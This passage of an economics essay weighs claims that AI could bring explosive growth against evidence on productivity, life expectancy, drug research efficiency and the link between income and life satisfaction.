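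Total factor productivity has also hardly grown, rising 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026 by one measure that adjusts for how hard firms work their staff and equipment. Labour productivity also pulled ahead of total factor productivity in the mid-1990s, at the start of the internet boom (Fortune, 2026), so the current gap is compatible with either view.

The newest figures slightly support Brynjolfsson's view. In the third quarter of 2026, output rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent with no increase in hours. But the BLS had first estimated productivity growth for that quarter at 3.6 percent. The revision also raised productivity growth over the whole year to 2.4 percent, from the 2.1 percent reported in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. With revisions this large, one quarter is weak evidence.

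### From faster tasks to a richer economy

Many controlled studies find that AI helps a good deal with particular tasks. In one study listed by Imas, 5,172 customer-support agents resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour with an AI assistant. But faster coding doesn't shorten a programmer's meetings or the wait for a colleague's review. A Danish study of 25,000 workers found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and it ruled out effects larger than 2 percent.

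Economists often move from tasks to the whole economy with a simple formula:

$$\text{productivity gain} = \text{share of the economy's tasks AI takes on} \times \text{average cost saving}.$$

Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), expects AI to take on about 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14 percent, which multiply to a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 percent over the decade. Aghion and Bunel, in *AI and Growth* (2024), get about 0.7 percentage points per year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that both use the same formula with different assumptions, so the tenfold difference comes from guesses about how many tasks AI will take over and how much it will save.

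The formula also treats AI as a single improvement, which would raise income once and leave later growth unchanged. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues identify two kinds of invention with longer-lasting effects. General-purpose technologies such as electricity keep improving and lead to further inventions, while tools such as the microscope make research more productive. They see suggestive evidence that generative AI is both. So far, though, few workers use AI heavily. In a Gallup survey from late 2025, half of American workers had used it at work, but only 13 percent used it daily.

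According to Feng, Furman expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. At 2.5 percent, output per hour would double every 28 years instead of every 47. That would be a very big change for ordinary households, but growth would still be far slower than Moore's law.

### The argument for explosive growth

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a widespread view that superintelligence could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If a century of 2 percent annual income growth happened in ten years, income would grow by about 22 percent a year and double every three and a half years.

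Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give the economic argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They ask whether growth could become about ten times faster than it is now. Economists commonly write output as

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha},$$

where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $A$ is the state of technology. Today a country can double its machines and buildings within a few decades, but it can't double its workers just by investing more. Doubling capital alone gives diminishing returns. If AI systems could do everything workers do, investment would increase both $K$ and $L$, and doubling both would double output.

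For example, suppose that every $100 worth of AI systems and other machines produces $60 of output a year after repairs, and owners reinvest half of it. The stock of machines then grows by 30 percent a year, and output doubles every 2.6 years, not far from the pace of Moore's law. This growth requires no new ideas, and it gets faster if some of the machines also do research and so raise $A$.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, and judge most of them unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Someone can accept this argument without expecting the change soon, since Erdil's own median forecast for full automation is 2040.

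In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects on society. In medicine, AI may well find candidate drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They therefore ask how trials could become quicker, for example by doing part of the testing in computer simulations. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI use in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

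The disagreement is mainly about how much work will continue to need people, and for how long. Suppose AI takes over 90 percent of all work at almost no cost, while the remaining 10 percent takes people as long as before and no other work can substitute for it. Income can then rise at most tenfold, by Amdahl's law. If that happened within ten years, income would grow by 26 percent a year, faster than any large economy has sustained. If it took fifty years, growth would be under 5 percent a year. In both cases, income stops rising at that limit. Explosive growth lasts only if AI keeps taking over the remaining work, including the work that customers, regulators and voters now want people to do.

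### The length of life

In 1840 Swedish women had the highest life expectancy in the world, at a little over 45 years. By 2000 Japanese women held the record, at almost 85. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, plotted the record for every year in between and found an almost perfectly straight line, rising by about 2.4 years per decade. Experts had repeatedly published limits that they said average life expectancy would never exceed, and a country typically exceeded each limit about five years after its publication.

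This rise is remarkable but linear. Gaining three months a year is annual growth of 0.6 percent when life expectancy is 45 years, but only 0.3 percent when it is 85.

There is a neat reason why steady medical progress might produce a straight line. An adult's risk of dying in a given year roughly doubles with every eight years of age. If better medicine halves the risk at every age, a 70-year-old faces the risk that a 62-year-old used to face, and people live about eight years longer. Halving the risk again adds only about another eight years. So life expectancy has logarithmic returns to safety, and death rates have to fall by about 2 percent a year, exponentially, to add three months to life each year. (Many of the earlier gains came instead from saving infants and children, for whom this rule doesn't hold.)

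Recent gains have been smaller. Japanese women's life expectancy rose by 2.5 years between 2000 and 2024, from 84.6 to 87.1, while the old trend would have added almost six. Women in Hong Kong live about a year longer, still well below the old trend. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky et al., 2024) found that improvement in the longest-lived populations had slowed since 1990. In the United States, life expectancy fell from 78.9 years in 2014 to 78.4 in 2023, mainly because of drug overdoses and Covid-19. At the pace of Moore's law, transistor counts would have risen more than twentyfold over those nine years.

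Income growth alone understates progress because it leaves out the value of longer lives, which can be large. In *The Health of Nations* (2002), Nordhaus estimated that Americans' longer lives in the twentieth century were worth about as much as all the growth in their other consumption. Counting both would roughly double the growth rate, from 2 to 4 percent a year, and shorten the doubling time to about 18 years. His estimate depends on how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death, which is hard to measure. Life expectancy has also risen more slowly since 2000, so the addition would be smaller today.

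### New drugs per research dollar

Drug research has become exponentially less efficient. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, counted the new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall. They named the trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelt backwards.

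Over the same decades, many drug research tools improved exponentially. Chemists could make and test far more molecules, and DNA sequencing became vastly cheaper. Scannell and colleagues suggest several reasons why these improvements didn't help more. A new drug has to be better than all the effective older drugs, which are now cheap generics. Regulators have become stricter after each safety scandal. Companies relied too much on testing huge numbers of molecules in the laboratory.

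In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Bosley explain why mass testing of molecules can disappoint. Researchers choose molecules using tests in cell cultures or animals, which only partly predict what will happen in patients. When good drugs are rare, raising the correlation between test results and effects in patients by just 0.1 (the maximum is 1) can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. By this reasoning, AI will help drug research much more if it predicts effects in people more accurately than if it only supplies more candidates.

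The decline stopped around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) reports that the number of new drugs per research dollar had begun to rise, and largely credits better knowledge of the causes of disease, especially from genetics. The US drug regulator approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024. But research spending also grew, so productivity has regained only a small part of what it lost. The number of new drugs is also a poor measure of benefit, because one cure for a common disease can do more good than ten treatments that each add a few weeks of life.

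A large Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows how large gains in efficiency and detection can lead to smaller gains in patients' health. Imas summarises the results for 105,934 women, half of whom had AI-supported screening. The AI reduced the number of scans that radiologists had to read by 44 percent and helped them find 29 percent more cancers. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which suggest that the screening missed something, fell by 12 percent, from 93 to 82. The effect on deaths matters most and will take years to measure.

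### Income and satisfaction with life

An extra thousand dollars matters more to someone who earns 10,000 a year than to someone who earns 100,000. The simplest way to express this is logarithmic utility:

$$U = a + b \ln y,$$

where $y$ is income, $U$ is wellbeing, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each doubling of income adds the same amount, $b \ln 2$. If income starts at $y_0$ and grows exponentially at rate $g$, then

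$$U = a + b \ln y_0 + b\,g\,t,$$

which is a straight line in time. Even if the economy followed Moore's law, wellbeing would rise only linearly, though the line would be much steeper.

Surveys suggest that wellbeing rises roughly with the logarithm of income. Gallup asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the average is about 0.6 points higher in countries with twice the income. In *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013), Stevenson and Wolfers found this pattern both between countries and between people within them, with no income beyond which it stopped. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), Killingsworth asked 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt, and their feelings also improved steadily with the logarithm of income.

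The wellbeing gained from extra income might diminish even faster than a logarithm implies. In *The marginal utility of income* (2008), Layard, Mayraz and Nickell used surveys from over 50 countries to estimate that each doubling of income adds about 16 percent less wellbeing than the one before. If that pattern continued, all future doublings together would add only about six times as much as the next one alone, so wellbeing would level off.

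These comparisons between richer and poorer people at the same time don't show that everyone becomes more satisfied when a whole country gets richer. In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), the economist Richard Easterlin found that rich Americans were happier than poor Americans, but that Americans as a group hadn't become clearly happier as their incomes grew. He argued that this was because people judge their income against that of others and get used to what they have. Later US surveys fit this pattern fairly well. About 30 percent of adults called themselves very happy in 1972, and a similar share did in 2018, after income per person had more than doubled.

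Stevenson and Wolfers replied in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008) that the United States is an exception. They found that satisfaction had risen with income in most European countries, and in Japan once they allowed for changes in survey questions. Easterlin and colleagues answered that such results came from short-run recoveries from recessions, and that the relation disappears over ten years or more.

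The dispute has lasted so long partly because the expected changes are small. If doubling income adds 0.6 points, growth of 2 percent a year adds only 0.17 points per decade, and rewording a survey question can easily hide a change that small. China is a better test because it grew so fast. Consumption per person rose at least fourfold between 1990 and 2010, which should have added about 1.2 points. In *China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010* (2012), Easterlin and colleagues found no increase. They thought lost jobs and a weaker safety net had cancelled the gains. Gallup's surveys since 2006 show a clear rise, so higher incomes may have helped once those losses eased.

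Wellbeing in rich countries is roughly flat if Easterlin is right, and rises in a straight line if his critics are right, but either way a survey with a top score of 10 couldn't show sustained exponential growth. People may change what they mean by a 7 as life around them improves, in which case scores would stay level while wellbeing rose. We also don't know whether the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Bond and Lang show that different assumptions about these steps can reverse which of two groups is happier on average.
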